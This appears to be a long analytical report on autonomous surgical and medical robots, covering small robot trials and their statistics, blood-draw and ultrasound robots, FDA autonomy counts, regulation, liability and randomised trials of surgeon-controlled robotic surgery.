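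Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a much lower success rate than 100%. If the robot's true success rate is *p*, the chance of eight successes in a row is *p⁸*. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

*p⁸ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/8) ≈ 0.63*

A robot that failed on 37% of gallbladders would still have about a one-in-40 chance of succeeding on all eight in this test. The true success rate may well be far higher than 63%, but eight gallbladders are too few to tell.

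By the same calculation, the robot would need 368 successes in a row to show that its success rate is at least 99%. Surgeons injure a bile duct in about 0.4% of planned keyhole gallbladder removals. To show that a robot's rate was lower, researchers would need about 920 consecutive operations without an injury. The patients would also have to be representative, including some whose ducts and arteries lie in unusual places.

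### How errors compound over a procedure

A long procedure can fail often even if each step is quite reliable. If a procedure has *n* steps, the robot must complete all of them, and each succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance of completing the whole procedure is

*P = pⁿ*

| Success on each step | 5 steps | 17 steps | 29 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 17% | 5% |
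| 95% | 77% | 42% | 23% |
| 99% | 95% | 84% | 75% |
| 99.7% | 99% | 95% | 92% |

To complete all 17 of SRT-H's tasks in 95% of attempts, a robot would need to succeed at each task 99.7% of the time, or fail about once in 330 tasks. A 97.3% success rate on each task would give an overall rate of only 63%, which is the lower limit of the range consistent with eight successes.

Recovering from mistakes makes the requirement easier to meet. Suppose a robot gets each step right first time in 95% of cases and corrects a share *r* of its mistakes. Its success rate on each step is then *1 − 0.05 × (1 − r)*, which reaches 99.7% when *r* is about 94%. So a robot that makes a mistake on one step in 20 could still finish 95% of procedures if it corrected nearly all of those mistakes. This is why SRT-H's recovery recordings are valuable. But they help only with mistakes that can be undone, such as a missed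 grasp, and no corrective instruction can undo cutting the wrong duct.

Steps in real operations are not independent, so a robot can complete more or fewer operations than the formula predicts. A slightly misplaced clip leaves less room for the next one. Small errors also take a robot trained by imitation into scenes that differ from the recordings it learned from, where its next movement is likely to be worse. But if most failures occur on a few difficult organs, the robot will finish more of the easy ones than the formula predicts.

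### Open-H and GR00T-H

The SRT-H dataset, with 20 hours of recordings from one laboratory, was the largest public dataset from a single surgical robot. In April 2026, Nelson and colleagues released a larger collection, Open-H-Embodiment. It has 780 hours of video with matching robot movements, from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot.

Operations on people account for 499 of those hours, almost all contributed by CMR Surgical, which makes the Versius robot. Another 119 hours come from phantoms and bench tasks, 84 from simulations, 75 from ex vivo tissue and only three from living animals. Nelson and colleagues mention force recordings in just one of the 119 datasets, which covers ultrasound scanning. The collection therefore gives robots many more surgical images to learn from but almost no data on how tissue feels.

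The team used 601 hours of the recordings to train GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model. This kind of neural network takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. GR00T-H began as GR00T-N1.6, a model the chip company NVIDIA built for general-purpose robots.

In the main test, a robot had to complete a stitch in a silicone pad by picking up the needle, passing it from one instrument to the other, driving it through the pad, pulling it out and tying a knot. The researchers gave GR00T-H and three rival models 20 attempts each. GR00T-H passed the needle across in all 20 attempts, drove it through the pad in 12 and finished the stitch in five. None of the rivals finished the stitch. ACT, a smaller model trained only on recordings of this task, and GR00T-N1.6 without the surgical training each drove the needle through in four attempts, and LingBot-VA did so in one.

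With 20 attempts per model, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 49% for GR00T-H and from 0% to 17% for each of the other models. Fisher's exact test on five successes against none gives a *p*-value of 0.047, which would not be significant after correcting for three comparisons. But GR00T-H also did better in other tests. When the researchers changed the wound and the lighting, it completed 54% of individual steps, compared with 30% for GR00T-N1.6 and 5% for ACT. It also did better than GR00T-N1.6 across three surgical robots. Surgical training data therefore probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

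The researchers then tested GR00T-H ex vivo on skin-on pork belly. They divided a stitch into 29 steps and tried each one ten times. The success rate averaged 64% but varied a lot between steps.

| Step | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Picking up the needle | 10 |
| Three knot-tying steps | 10, 10, 10 |
| Three steps wrapping the thread | 8, 4, 8 |
| Opening the wound | 4 |
| Readjusting | 4 |
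| Three attempts to grab the thread's tail | 5, 6, 3 |
| Two steps cutting the thread | 2, 3 |

The researchers tested each step separately, so the 64% is an average success rate for single steps, not the robot's chance of finishing a stitch. If the steps were independent, the success rates of the ten weakest in the table would multiply to a chance of about one in 4,500, even if the other 19 steps never failed. That figure is very rough because the robot attempted each step only ten times, but it shows that a robot with a respectable average on single steps can still be very unlikely to complete the whole procedure.

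Nelson and colleagues suggest that cutting failed so often because the movement is quick and must be precise. But SRT-H made both cuts on all eight gallbladders. The tasks differ, since a thread is much thinner than a duct and easily moves out of the scissors' way. Still, SRT-H's success makes it unlikely that robots generally need to feel the blades closing in order to cut.

GR00T-H also has no way to detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves. Most of its training recordings show successful work, so it has had little chance to learn to recognize a developing problem.

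### SurgVLA-Bench and the restricted camera view

In June 2026, Sun, He and colleagues published *SurgVLA-Bench*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing vision-language-action models. They trained four general-purpose models on more than 800 simulated demonstrations and tested each model 50 times on each of eight tasks.

| Simulated task | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze | 36% | 76% | 78% | 0% |
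| Pick up a needle | 2% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Touch tissue to seal it with electric current | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up gauze among other objects | 8% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle among other objects | 2% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Clip the correct part of a vessel | 72% | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Pick up an object and put it in place | 0% | 56% | 12% | 0% |
| Put gauze on a bleeding organ | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

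Sun and colleagues give several reasons for these poor results, including scarce surgical data and interference between tasks learned together. They put most weight on the endoscope's narrow view, in which instruments hide the target and depth is hard to judge.

Their own results suggest that training mattered more than the camera view. SmolVLA never picked up the gauze after learning several tasks together. It consistently moved to the right place but did not close its gripper. When the researchers trained it on that task alone, it succeeded 82% of the time. OpenVLA also did better at finding gauze among other objects when it was trained on simpler scenes. The camera view presumably stayed the same in both comparisons. To show that the view was the main problem, the researchers would have had to widen it, or add a second camera, and measure the improvement.

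The benchmark cannot test the importance of touch because its simulator does not calculate grasp forces. If the instrument is in the right position and closes in the right way, the object attaches to it. The robots therefore failed to handle needles in a simulation that had no grasp forces to sense.

### Learning from surgical video and world models

Video of real operations is plentiful, but most of it lacks a record of how the instruments moved. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) described a way to estimate the missing movements. The software adjusts a computer model of the instrument until it matches one video frame, repeats this for the next frame, and takes the difference between the two positions as the movement. It misplaced a needle driver by an average of 6.3 mm and scissors by 9.5 mm, which are large errors in surgery. But any part of the error that is the same in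 both frames cancels out when one position is subtracted from the other.

The researchers trained robots to pick up a needle and to cut a clipped duct or artery. Some learned only from demonstrations on phantoms, and others also learned from video. Each made 20 attempts in each setting. Adding video raised the average success rate for picking up a needle by 29 percentage points on pig liver and gallbladder, and by 14 points on chicken breast with fake blood. For cutting, it raised the average success rate by 42 points on normal pig gallbladders and by 23 points on abnormal or partly dissected ones.

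Doubling the number of phantom demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 slightly improved needle pick-up on the phantom but made it worse on tissue. The robots seem to have needed more varied scenes, and extra demonstrations in the same scene made them more specialised.

The phantom-trained robots mostly failed by misjudging where the target was or how far away. In the cutting task, they could head for the wrong tube. In a patient, this might mean cutting the common bile duct.

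Another experiment suggests that the robots were not making full use of their images. Chen and colleagues used a separate network to find the needle's position and direction in the first camera frame, and gave this to the robot as an extra input. Success rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the setting. By the data-processing inequality, this input could not contain any information about that needle beyond what was in the image, so the robot had failed to extract information that was already available to it.

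The label "surgical video" makes the cutting result sound more general than it is. The video for that task came from the SRT-H dataset, so the robots had already been trained on pig gallbladders in a similar arrangement. To test whether the estimated movements mattered, the researchers set them all to zero, and the average gain for needle pick-up on tissue fell from 16.7 points to 2.5. But training on zeros teaches the network to keep the instrument still, which may itself worsen performance. A fairer test would have trained the network on the pictures without any movements to copy.

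Video can also train a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built one that predicts the next few moments of video together with the movements that would produce them. The robot makes the first few movements, and the model then predicts again from the resulting view. The model first learns from video alone, so it needs demonstrations with recorded movements only for the second stage of training.

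Training on video first raised average success on four simulated tasks from 63.5% to 77.8% with the same number of those demonstrations. The largest gains came in tasks that involved contact or two instruments working together. This suggests that a robot can learn something useful about contact from video. But simulated objects behave more predictably than living tissue.

World models can also replace some physical testing. Nelson and colleagues trained one that generates video of the result of a series of planned movements, starting from a single image. They used a related model to choose between versions of GR00T-H before testing on a real robot. That model's successor made less accurate predictions for tissue than for bench tasks. Its predictions, like force estimates from video, are also limited because a camera does not show how stiff tissue is.

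### Robots at work in living animals

Autonomous robots have done much less in living animals. In 2025 a team led by Dou Qi at the Chinese University of Hong Kong tested one robot in a live pig on several surgical tasks, including holding tissue aside and packing gauze. The university describes the test as a world first in *The surgeon's third hand* (2025). The robot used only images from its camera to guide its work.

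According to CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation*, the control program identifies objects in the image, estimates their positions, chooses a movement, and then tracks the instrument visually to steer it to the target. It learned its tasks in SurRoL, the simulator that Sun's team also used. MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery* reports that the program then ran on a real robot without further training, first on pig stomach ex vivo and then in one live pig weighing about 30 kg.

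This is good evidence that a robot can do some useful work by sight in a body that breathes and bleeds, but one pig is far too few to estimate how often it would fail. Packing gauze also doesn't require much precision, since a few millimetres of error usually does no harm. Holding tissue aside is a better test of how well a robot manages without touch, but only if researchers measure how hard it pulls and check the tissue afterwards.

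Another robot has worked by itself through entire operations, but it only held and moved the camera. Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested it while surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs, as described in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*. The program identifies the stage of the operation, predicts where the surgeon wants to look, and determines whether moving the camera is worth the disturbance. The researchers report that it gave a steadier and more useful view than human assistants.

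The program identified the stage of recorded operations with 93.5% accuracy. It was weakest at recognising pauses, partly because blood or smoke could hide the view. That error matters little for a camera holder, which can wait until the view clears, but a robot with scissors would need to detect the blocked view and stop.

Gao and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which a robot working by itself injected targets in the retinas of living animals. They list SRT-H among the live-animal studies too, but it was tested on gallbladders that came from a supplier and were already outside the body.

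A surgeon controlled all the movements of the humanoid robot that Liang's team used to remove gallbladders from two live pigs, so the experiment is evidence about hardware. The team had to set up or reposition the robot 12 times over the two operations. If the robot operated by itself, its program would have to work out again after each repositioning where the instruments were in relation to the camera. The surgeon could do that by making a small movement and watching the screen.

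### Touch, vision, data or control

Missing touch is probably not the main cause of failure in the tasks that robots have tried so far. The research assistants who recorded SRT-H's demonstrations did the same tasks through the same kind of robot, apparently without force feedback. By the teleoperation argument, the images and machinery were therefore good enough for a person. The assistants had a three-dimensional view, though, while the robots in the SurgVIL experiments had one image from the endoscope and one from a small camera on the instrument. Some of those robots' depth errors may come from this poorer view as well as from poorer interpretation.

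The effects of scarce data and poor vision are hard to separate, because more varied data made the robots better at finding their targets. This suggests that many visual errors will become less common as collections like Open-H grow. Extra phantom demonstrations brought no improvement, which is also why the total number of hours is a poor guide to progress. Nearly all of Open-H's recordings of living tissue come from operations with one kind of robot, the Versius, so they may be less varied than their 500 or so hours suggest.

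Robots also fail because of how they are controlled. Many vision-language-action models plan a series of movements from one image and carry them all out before taking another. If tissue slips in the meantime, the robot continues with an outdated plan. In *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make the robot take a new image sooner when its plan is unreliable.

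Their model generates each plan from random numbers. The researchers have it generate a second plan from slightly different numbers and compare the two. The robot carries out the movements where the two plans stay close together. Once they diverge, it stops, takes a new image and plans again. On a soft phantom, success at finding, lifting and cutting out a piece of tissue rose from 55% to 80%. Success at picking up a needle and passing it between instruments rose only from 55% to 60%.

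The method needs no new sensor and no further demonstrations, so any improvement comes from control. It makes sense that the method would help more with tissue, which changes shape during the movement, than with a rigid needle. But the larger gain, from 11 to 16 successes in 20 attempts each, could be luck (*p* = 0.18, Fisher's exact test).

Mechanical wear is another control problem. While Nelson's team was testing GR00T-H, the cables in the instruments wore and the same commands began to produce slightly different movements. ACT did worse than in its original published tests, while GR00T-H still finished a quarter of its stitches. Training on data from many robots may have made GR00T-H less dependent on the exact behaviour of any one robot.

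Touch could still matter more than these experiments suggest. GR00T-H was weakest at steps that involve pulling on skin or handling a loose thread, where a person would normally feel the tension. Those steps are also difficult to judge by eye and require fine movements, so the lack of touch is only one possible explanation. The researchers also chose tasks that people can already do by sight when operating a robot. None of the robots had to find a hard nodule under a normal surface.

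The usual measure of success also misses the most likely harm from a lack of touch. Researchers generally count an attempt as successful if the robot completes the task without obvious damage. SRT-H could have pulled on a gallbladder much harder than a surgeon would and still have scored eight out of eight, because a removed organ cannot bruise or develop a leak two days later. A comparison of otherwise identical robots with and without force sensing would therefore have to track pulling forces and the animals' recovery as well as completed tasks. Open-H could not supply the training data for that experiment, but the da Vinci 5's force recordings might supply some of it.

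## Early studies of robots that act on patients with some autonomy

Robots already draw blood, hold ultrasound probes, mill bone, harvest hair follicles and aim radiation at tumours without a person steering. These jobs can be hard for people, but they suit a machine because the target barely moves, a scan or camera shows it clearly, and the machine can usually stop partway without endangering the patient. Removing an inflamed gallbladder lacks these advantages, and a robot that stopped during a bleed would leave the patient worse off.

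According to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), most work on autonomy has focused on structured procedures such as bone surgery, laser eye surgery and needle placement. The paper reports only three studies in which a robot removed a tumour-like mass by itself.

### Drawing blood

The Aletta, made by the Dutch company Vitestro, performs nearly all of a blood draw by itself. The FDA (2026) authorised it on August 19 for adults in outpatient settings. A supervisor trained to draw blood starts each session and may oversee up to three machines at once.

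The supervisor first loads labelled tubes in the right order. The patient rests an arm in the machine, and either the patient or the supervisor presses a button. The machine uses near-infrared light to model the arm and find a place to start looking for veins. An ultrasound probe then measures the veins' depth, width and direction, while a spray of alcohol disinfects the skin and helps the sound pass into it. Doppler ultrasound, which detects the direction of blood flow, distinguishes veins from arteries.

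If no vein is suitable, the machine does not attempt a draw. Otherwise it applies a tourniquet and pushes the needle towards the middle of the vein at a set speed. Once it detects blood, it fills the tubes one after another and turns them over to mix the contents. It then withdraws and discards the needle, presses on the puncture and bandages it. The supervisor checks that the tubes are full. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw stops.

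A phlebotomist often finds a vein by feeling for it with a fingertip. The Aletta uses ultrasound instead, which can also find veins too deep to feel. In this task, at least, a different sensor compensates for the lack of touch.

The published evidence on the autonomous blood-draw robot comes from ADOPT, an industry-funded trial at three Dutch outpatient departments in 2025. Epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) summarises the results. The robot found no suitable vein in 110 of 1,743 patients and left them to a phlebotomist. Among the other 1,633, the first needle stick succeeded in 94.5%, within the 93–97% range in published studies of trained American phlebotomists. Adverse events occurred in 0.6% of draws. All were mild, and most were fainting-type reactions.

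That comparison is too favorable to the machine. Its success rate was 88.5% if the patients it turned away count as failures, and the trial had no comparison group of phlebotomists. The machine succeeded in 92.7% of people who described their veins as difficult, while phlebotomists typically manage 75–85%, but the 110 patients it turned away probably included some of those with the most difficult veins. Still, patients who are turned away have only a short wait, which is better than a failed needle insertion.

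The company's early figures were more favourable, with Albert (2025) reporting a 99% success rate for difficult veins from data presented at a conference. The trial's lead author, Luuk Giesen, is Vitestro's chief medical officer (*Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device*, Clinical Chemistry, 2026). An independent trial that randomised patients to the machine or a phlebotomist would be more convincing.

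Other blood-drawing robots came first. Rutgers' *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device* reports 87% success in 31 people. *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes MagicNurse, which received its Chinese production licence in 2020. It succeeded in 94.3% of 5,966 punctures at a Shanghai hospital. The researchers included staff from the robot's maker.

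MagicNurse took 205 seconds to fill four tubes, while nurses took 52. The Aletta takes about 150 seconds per draw, so a supervisor with three machines could complete a draw every 50 seconds at best, roughly the pace of one of those nurses. Nurses also need time between patients, so the machines may save more work than this comparison shows, but one supervisor with three machines probably does not do the work of three phlebotomists.

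### Robotic ultrasound

An ultrasound robot must press hard enough to get a clear image without hurting the patient. *A Robotic Ultrasound System for Automated Abdominal Aorta Screening* describes a robot that controls the probe's path over the skin and its contact force together. The operator marks the region to scan and confirms the acceptable range of force. The robot then sweeps the probe across the abdomen, selects the best images and measures the width of the aorta, the body's main artery.

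The robot obtained usable images in all ten volunteers, and its measurements were generally within the accepted tolerance for screening. But the volunteers were healthy and cooperative, and nine were aged 20 to 30, so the test does not show whether the robot can find a dangerously widened aorta in an older person. The woman with the inflamed gallbladder would be harder to scan because she would flinch when the probe pressed on the sore place.

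Other robots scan the neck. *Comprehensive review of reinforcement learning for medical ultrasound imaging* reports that one took an average of 213 seconds to scan one lobe of the thyroid in 70 people, while five doctors took 67 seconds in a separate group of 13. The robot was slower partly because it kept replanning its path and limiting its force. A robot for the carotid arteries captured usable three-dimensional images in 86.1% of attempts, according to *Review of Linear-Array-Transducer-Based Volumetric Ultrasound Imaging Techniques and Their Biomedical Applications*. That success rate would be poor for surgery, but someone can repeat a failed scan by hand.

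The ARTHUR robot checks the hands of people with rheumatoid arthritis for inflamed joints, a task physicians traditionally do partly by touch. A camera locates each joint, and a robotic arm places an ordinary ultrasound probe over it. *Diagnostic performance and reliability of robotic ultrasonography and artificial intelligence-driven synovitis assessment* describes a Copenhagen trial that included patients with at least one swollen hand joint but excluded those with severe deformities. Deformed joints are probably harder for a robot to locate, and they are common in people who have had the disease for a long time.

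In *Validation of a tele-robotic ultrasound system for abdomen and thyroid gland explorations*, by contrast, a person steered the probe remotely in all 88 robotic scans, so the study is evidence only about the hardware.

### Machines that carry out a plan

Several established machines act on the body by following a plan that a clinician has approved. Bone-milling robots such as TSolution One depend on registration, in which the surgeon matches the patient's bone to the scan used for planning. Registration gives the robot the bone's position, so the robot does not have to recognise the bone, provided the bone does not shift.

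Hair-transplant robots work on a softer target that is easy to see. According to the maker's description in Lee and colleagues, the ARTAS iX uses a camera to track individual follicles, adjusts for the patient's movements and lines up its tool to harvest each follicle at the right angle. If it makes a mistake, the patient usually loses only a few hairs.

In radiosurgery, clinicians plan a dose of radiation for a target inside the skull, and a machine delivers it while they supervise. No instrument touches the target, so the machine needs neither a sense of touch nor dexterity. Gumbs and colleagues point out that such machines follow programmed instructions and have not learned the task. The use of these machines shows that hospitals accept autonomous action on patients, but it does not show that an AI system could cope with unfamiliar anatomy.

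Dental robots vary in how much they do alone. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* distinguishes semi-active robots, which drill after the dentist positions them in the mouth, from active ones, which reach the site themselves. *Robotic Computer‐Assisted Dental Implant Surgery Versus Free‐Hand and Guided Techniques* includes two randomised trials of robots that worked with minimal input from the surgeon during the operation.

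Robot autonomy may advance furthest next in knee surgery. In July 2025 MedTech Dive reported Monogram Technologies' announcement that its robot had completed the first fully autonomous knee replacement using a saw, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. The company plans 102 operations with three months of follow-up, which is too short to show whether the implants loosen after several years.

Zimmer Biomet has since acquired the technology. The company's *Three Things You Won’t Want to Miss* calls this version "surgeon-guided fully autonomous", so a surgeon evidently still has a role. Zimmer Biomet plans to launch it in late 2027 or early 2028, according to MedTech Dive.

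### The first robotic cataract operations

In cataract surgery, a surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. Surgeons can hold the eye still and use cameras to see directly into it. But the clear membrane around the lens is only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, and if it tears, the gel behind it can move forward.

Horizon Surgical Systems, a spin-off from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), announced the first robotic cataract operations in October 2025. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) reports ten patients and no adverse events. It describes a surgeon controlling the instruments inside the eye from a console, which would be level 1 autonomy.

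The surgeon, Uday Devgan, described more autonomy than that to Guttman Krader in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*. He fully controlled the robot in five operations and combined control with supervision in the other five. During the supervised parts, the robot presumably moved by itself. AI software identifies the eye's tissues using a camera and optical coherence tomography, a scan that measures depth with light, and helps guide the robot's arms.

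Neither account specifies which steps Devgan supervised, how long they lasted or how often he had to take over. The ten operations are therefore weak evidence that the robot could operate inside an eye alone, though they are encouraging evidence that it can work there. In laboratory tests, the tip of its tool was accurate to 0.053 mm. That error is many times the thickness of the membrane, so the robot has to correct its position from live images.

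Devgan says he is "100% certain" that during his career an autonomous robot will outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons. He also expects a surgeon to supervise every operation, possibly from thousands of miles away.

ForSight Robotics announced in 2026 that surgeons had used its JASPER robot in 26 cataract operations without having to switch to manual surgery. Surgical Robotics Technology's *ForSight Robotics Announces Significant Milestone in the Clinical Evolution of Ophthalmic Robotics* reproduces the announcement, which calls the operations "fully robotic-assisted". This means that the surgeon used the robot for the whole operation, controlling every step by teleoperation. All the patients went home the same day, but the company gives no figures for complications or for eyesight afterwards.

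### US-cleared surgical robots by level of autonomy

Lee and colleagues searched almost 38,000 FDA records and found 49 surgical robots with clearances between 2015 and 2023. Some had first reached the market earlier.

| Level of autonomy | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 (86%) | 13 |
| 2 | 4 (8%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 (6%) | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | None |

The level 3 robots were the bone-milling and hair-transplant machines and a robot for prostate biopsies. The biopsy robot proposes where to take samples and positions the needle guide.

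Two reviews from August and October 2026, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* and *The robotic PIANO*, still use this count. The FDA has cleared at least four more robots since the count: the da Vinci 5 in 2024, Monogram's semi-autonomous knee robot in March 2025, and Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, whose clearances MedTech Dive reported in December 2025. These four bring the total to at least 53. At least 45 of those are at level 1, because surgeons teleoperate all the new robots except Monogram's.

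The count probably excludes the Aletta because drawing blood is not usually considered surgery. But the Aletta could qualify for level 4 under the usual definitions, since it performs most of a procedure with minimal human input. A count limited to surgery therefore understates how much autonomy regulators have accepted.

### Permission to test and sell

Some specialists think rules and responsibility now limit medical robots more than the technology does. The *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) says participants agreed that the technological foundations already exist, but that standard evaluations and routes into clinical use are missing.

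The Aletta's history partly supports this view. It received European approval in 2024 and, according to the company, had drawn blood from patients more than 6,000 times by July 2025, but it could not go on sale in the United States until August 2026. For soft-tissue surgery, however, the technology itself is unfinished. SRT-H needed a person to expose the ducts before it could start, and GR00T-H finished only a quarter of its stitches. The workshop's participants also called for breakthroughs in perception and in modelling how tissue behaves.

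Before testing a high-risk device on patients in the United States, a company normally needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA and approval from an ethics board. It must submit the results of earlier tests, including any on animals, and a plan for protecting patients. The first trial may be an early feasibility study, which is deliberately small. MedTech Dive describes one in which a surgeon used the Symani, a microsurgery robot, to restore blood supply to the brain in three adults. A company would currently struggle to get an autonomous surgical robot to this stage, because so few have worked in living animals.

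Selling the device requires separate permission. Of the 49 robots in Lee's count, 44 went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. The other five used the De Novo route, which is for devices with no such predecessor. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which small changes, each cleared by comparison with an earlier device, add up to a very different machine.

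A level 4 or 5 surgical robot might need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest and most expensive route. It is also legally unclear whether a robot that makes its own decisions is practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate.

Software that keeps learning creates another difficulty. Gumbs and colleagues argue that European device rules assume a product stays the same after certification. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the United States, a maker can submit a plan for future changes and then make them without a new application each time. Such a plan could cover retraining a robot on more operations of the same kind, but the maker has to specify the changes in advance.

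### Who is liable when a robot injures a patient

If a robot cut the wrong duct, a court could hold the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer liable. In their white paper for SAGES, an American society of surgeons, Hashimoto and colleagues find few precedents. They expect the surgeon to remain responsible for meeting the standard of care, which is the care a reasonably competent surgeon would provide. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software.

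Manufacturers could be liable for a defective design, poor testing or failing to warn users about a robot's limits. Hospitals could be liable for choosing an unsuitable system or failing to update it. Contracts between the two can shift the cost.

Holding the surgeon responsible makes most sense if the surgeon can catch the robot's mistakes. Hashimoto and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, which would probably be worse with a robot that rarely fails. Even an attentive surgeon may not react before the robot's scissors close. *Artificial Intelligence in Head and Neck Surgical Oncology* suggests that liability may shift towards developers and hospitals as systems become more independent. If it does, a manufacturer would have a financial reason to keep a surgeon formally in control even after its robot can work without one.

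Overruling the machine might not protect the surgeon from blame either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged cases where AI had recommended departing from standard care. When the patient did badly, clinicians who rejected the advice were blamed no less than those who followed it.

### Why it takes many cases to show that a harm is rare

A trial without any injuries does not prove that the risk is zero. The calculation is like the one for SRT-H's eight successes, but with a cut-off of 5% instead of 2.5%. If *p* is the chance of an injury in each of *n* independent operations, the highest plausible rate comes from:

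*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of *1 − p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If no injuries occur in 1,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

The table applies the rule to the studies above, but uses the exact formula for the three smallest. The last row uses the planned enrolment for all phases of ADOPT, as listed in FindATrial's *Testing a device for automated blood drawing*.

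| Cases without the event | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| Horizon's 5 partly supervised operations, no adverse events | 45% |
| All 10 Horizon operations, no adverse events | 26% |
| ForSight's 26 operations, no switch to manual surgery | 11% |
| Monogram's 102 planned operations, if a given injury never occurs | 2.9% |
| ADOPT's 1,633 attempted draws, no serious adverse events | 0.18% |
| ADOPT's 44,658 planned participants, if no serious events occur | 0.007% |

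A rate of 0.18% would mean 1,800 serious injuries in every million blood draws. The true rate is probably far lower, because a needle in an arm vein seldom does lasting damage, but the trial alone is not enough to show this.

Surgical trials would also need to be large. To show that a robot injures bile ducts less often than surgeons do in planned gallbladder removals (0.4%), researchers would need 750 operations without an injury by the rule of three, or about 920 under the stricter cut-off. A robot with a true injury rate of 0.2%, half the surgeons' rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 750 operations without an injury. If one injury occurred, the trial would need about 1,190 operations to support the same conclusion.

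These calculations also assume that the robot stays the same. Between October 2025 and June 2026, Horizon added a second arm that works inside the eye and improved the AI that interprets the images, so its first ten operations are only indirect evidence about the current machine. A company that keeps improving its robot may never complete enough operations with one version to measure how often a rare injury occurs before approval, so it would have to monitor patients after the robot goes on sale.

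## Randomised trials of surgeon-controlled robotic surgery

Unlike autonomous surgical robots, surgeon-controlled robots have been tested in large randomised trials. These trials assign patients at random to robotic or non-robotic surgery, so the two groups should be alike in age, health and disease. Patients generally do about as well in the long run after robotic surgery as after open surgery, and recover somewhat faster. Robotic surgery had clearly better results than keyhole surgery in one large trial of rectal cancer, but no better results in trials of hernia repair.

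### Why the comparison group matters

A robotic operation differs from an open one in both the size of the incisions and the use of a robot. Smaller wounds tend to mean less blood loss and an earlier return home, whoever or whatever holds the instruments. A trial against open surgery therefore measures the sum of two effects:

*robotic − open = (keyhole − open) + (robotic − keyhole)*

Suppose patients stay in hospital for eight days after open surgery, six after keyhole surgery and six after robotic surgery. A trial comparing robotic with open surgery would show a stay two days shorter, even though the robot contributed nothing. Estimating the robot's own effect requires a trial that compares robotic with keyhole surgery.

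Open surgery can still be the right comparison for a patient whose hospital doesn't offer the operation by ordinary keyhole methods. Some operations are so awkward with straight instruments that few surgeons attempt them by keyhole. If a robot makes small incisions practical in those cases, the faster recovery is partly due to the robot.

The table gives the main results of five trials. The intervals for Brisbane, RAZOR and REAL are approximate, calculated from each group's published results.

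| Trial | Compared with | Patients | Main outcome | Robotic | Other group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisbane, prostate | Open | 326 | Urinary score out of 100 at 2 years | 91.3 | 90.9 | 0.5 higher (2.0 lower to 3.0 higher) |
| RAZOR, bladder | Open | 302 | Alive without progression at 2 years | 72.3% | 71.6% | 0.7 points higher (9 lower to 11 higher) |
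| iROC, bladder | Open | 338 | Days alive and out of hospital, out of 90 | 82 | 80 | 2.2 days more (0.5 to 3.9 more) |
| ROLARR, rectum | Keyhole | 471 | Switch to open surgery | 8.1% | 12.2% | 4.1 points lower (9.6 lower to 1.4 higher) |
| REAL, rectum | Keyhole | 1,240 | Cancer back in or near the pelvis within 3 years | 1.6% | 4.0% | 2.4 points lower (4.3 to 0.5 lower) |

### Prostate removal

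Removing the prostate can damage the nerves needed for erections and the muscle that holds back urine. Surgeons hoped that the robot's magnified view and wristed instruments would help them spare both. The Brisbane trial randomised 326 men with early prostate cancer to robotic or open surgery between 2010 and 2014.

*Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy*, by Coughlin, Yaxley and colleagues, reported the results after two years. Urinary scores were almost identical, and the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a small benefit. Sexual function scores averaged 45.7 out of 100 after robotic surgery and 46.9 after open surgery. The interval for that difference runs from about 8 points worse with the robot to 5 points better, so the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

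Fewer men in the robotic group had signs that their cancer had returned (4 against 13). Coughlin and colleagues ran two statistical tests on this result. One showed a significant difference, and the other failed to show that the two operations were equivalent, which the researchers had defined as a difference of less than 10 percentage points. These results are consistent because the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 11 points, which excludes zero but extends past 10.

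The researchers advise caution about the cancer result because the two groups did not receive standardised care after surgery, and some men had further cancer treatment. They also left out the 18 men who withdrew before surgery, 12 of whom had been assigned to open surgery. If those men withdrew because they wanted the robot, the remaining groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

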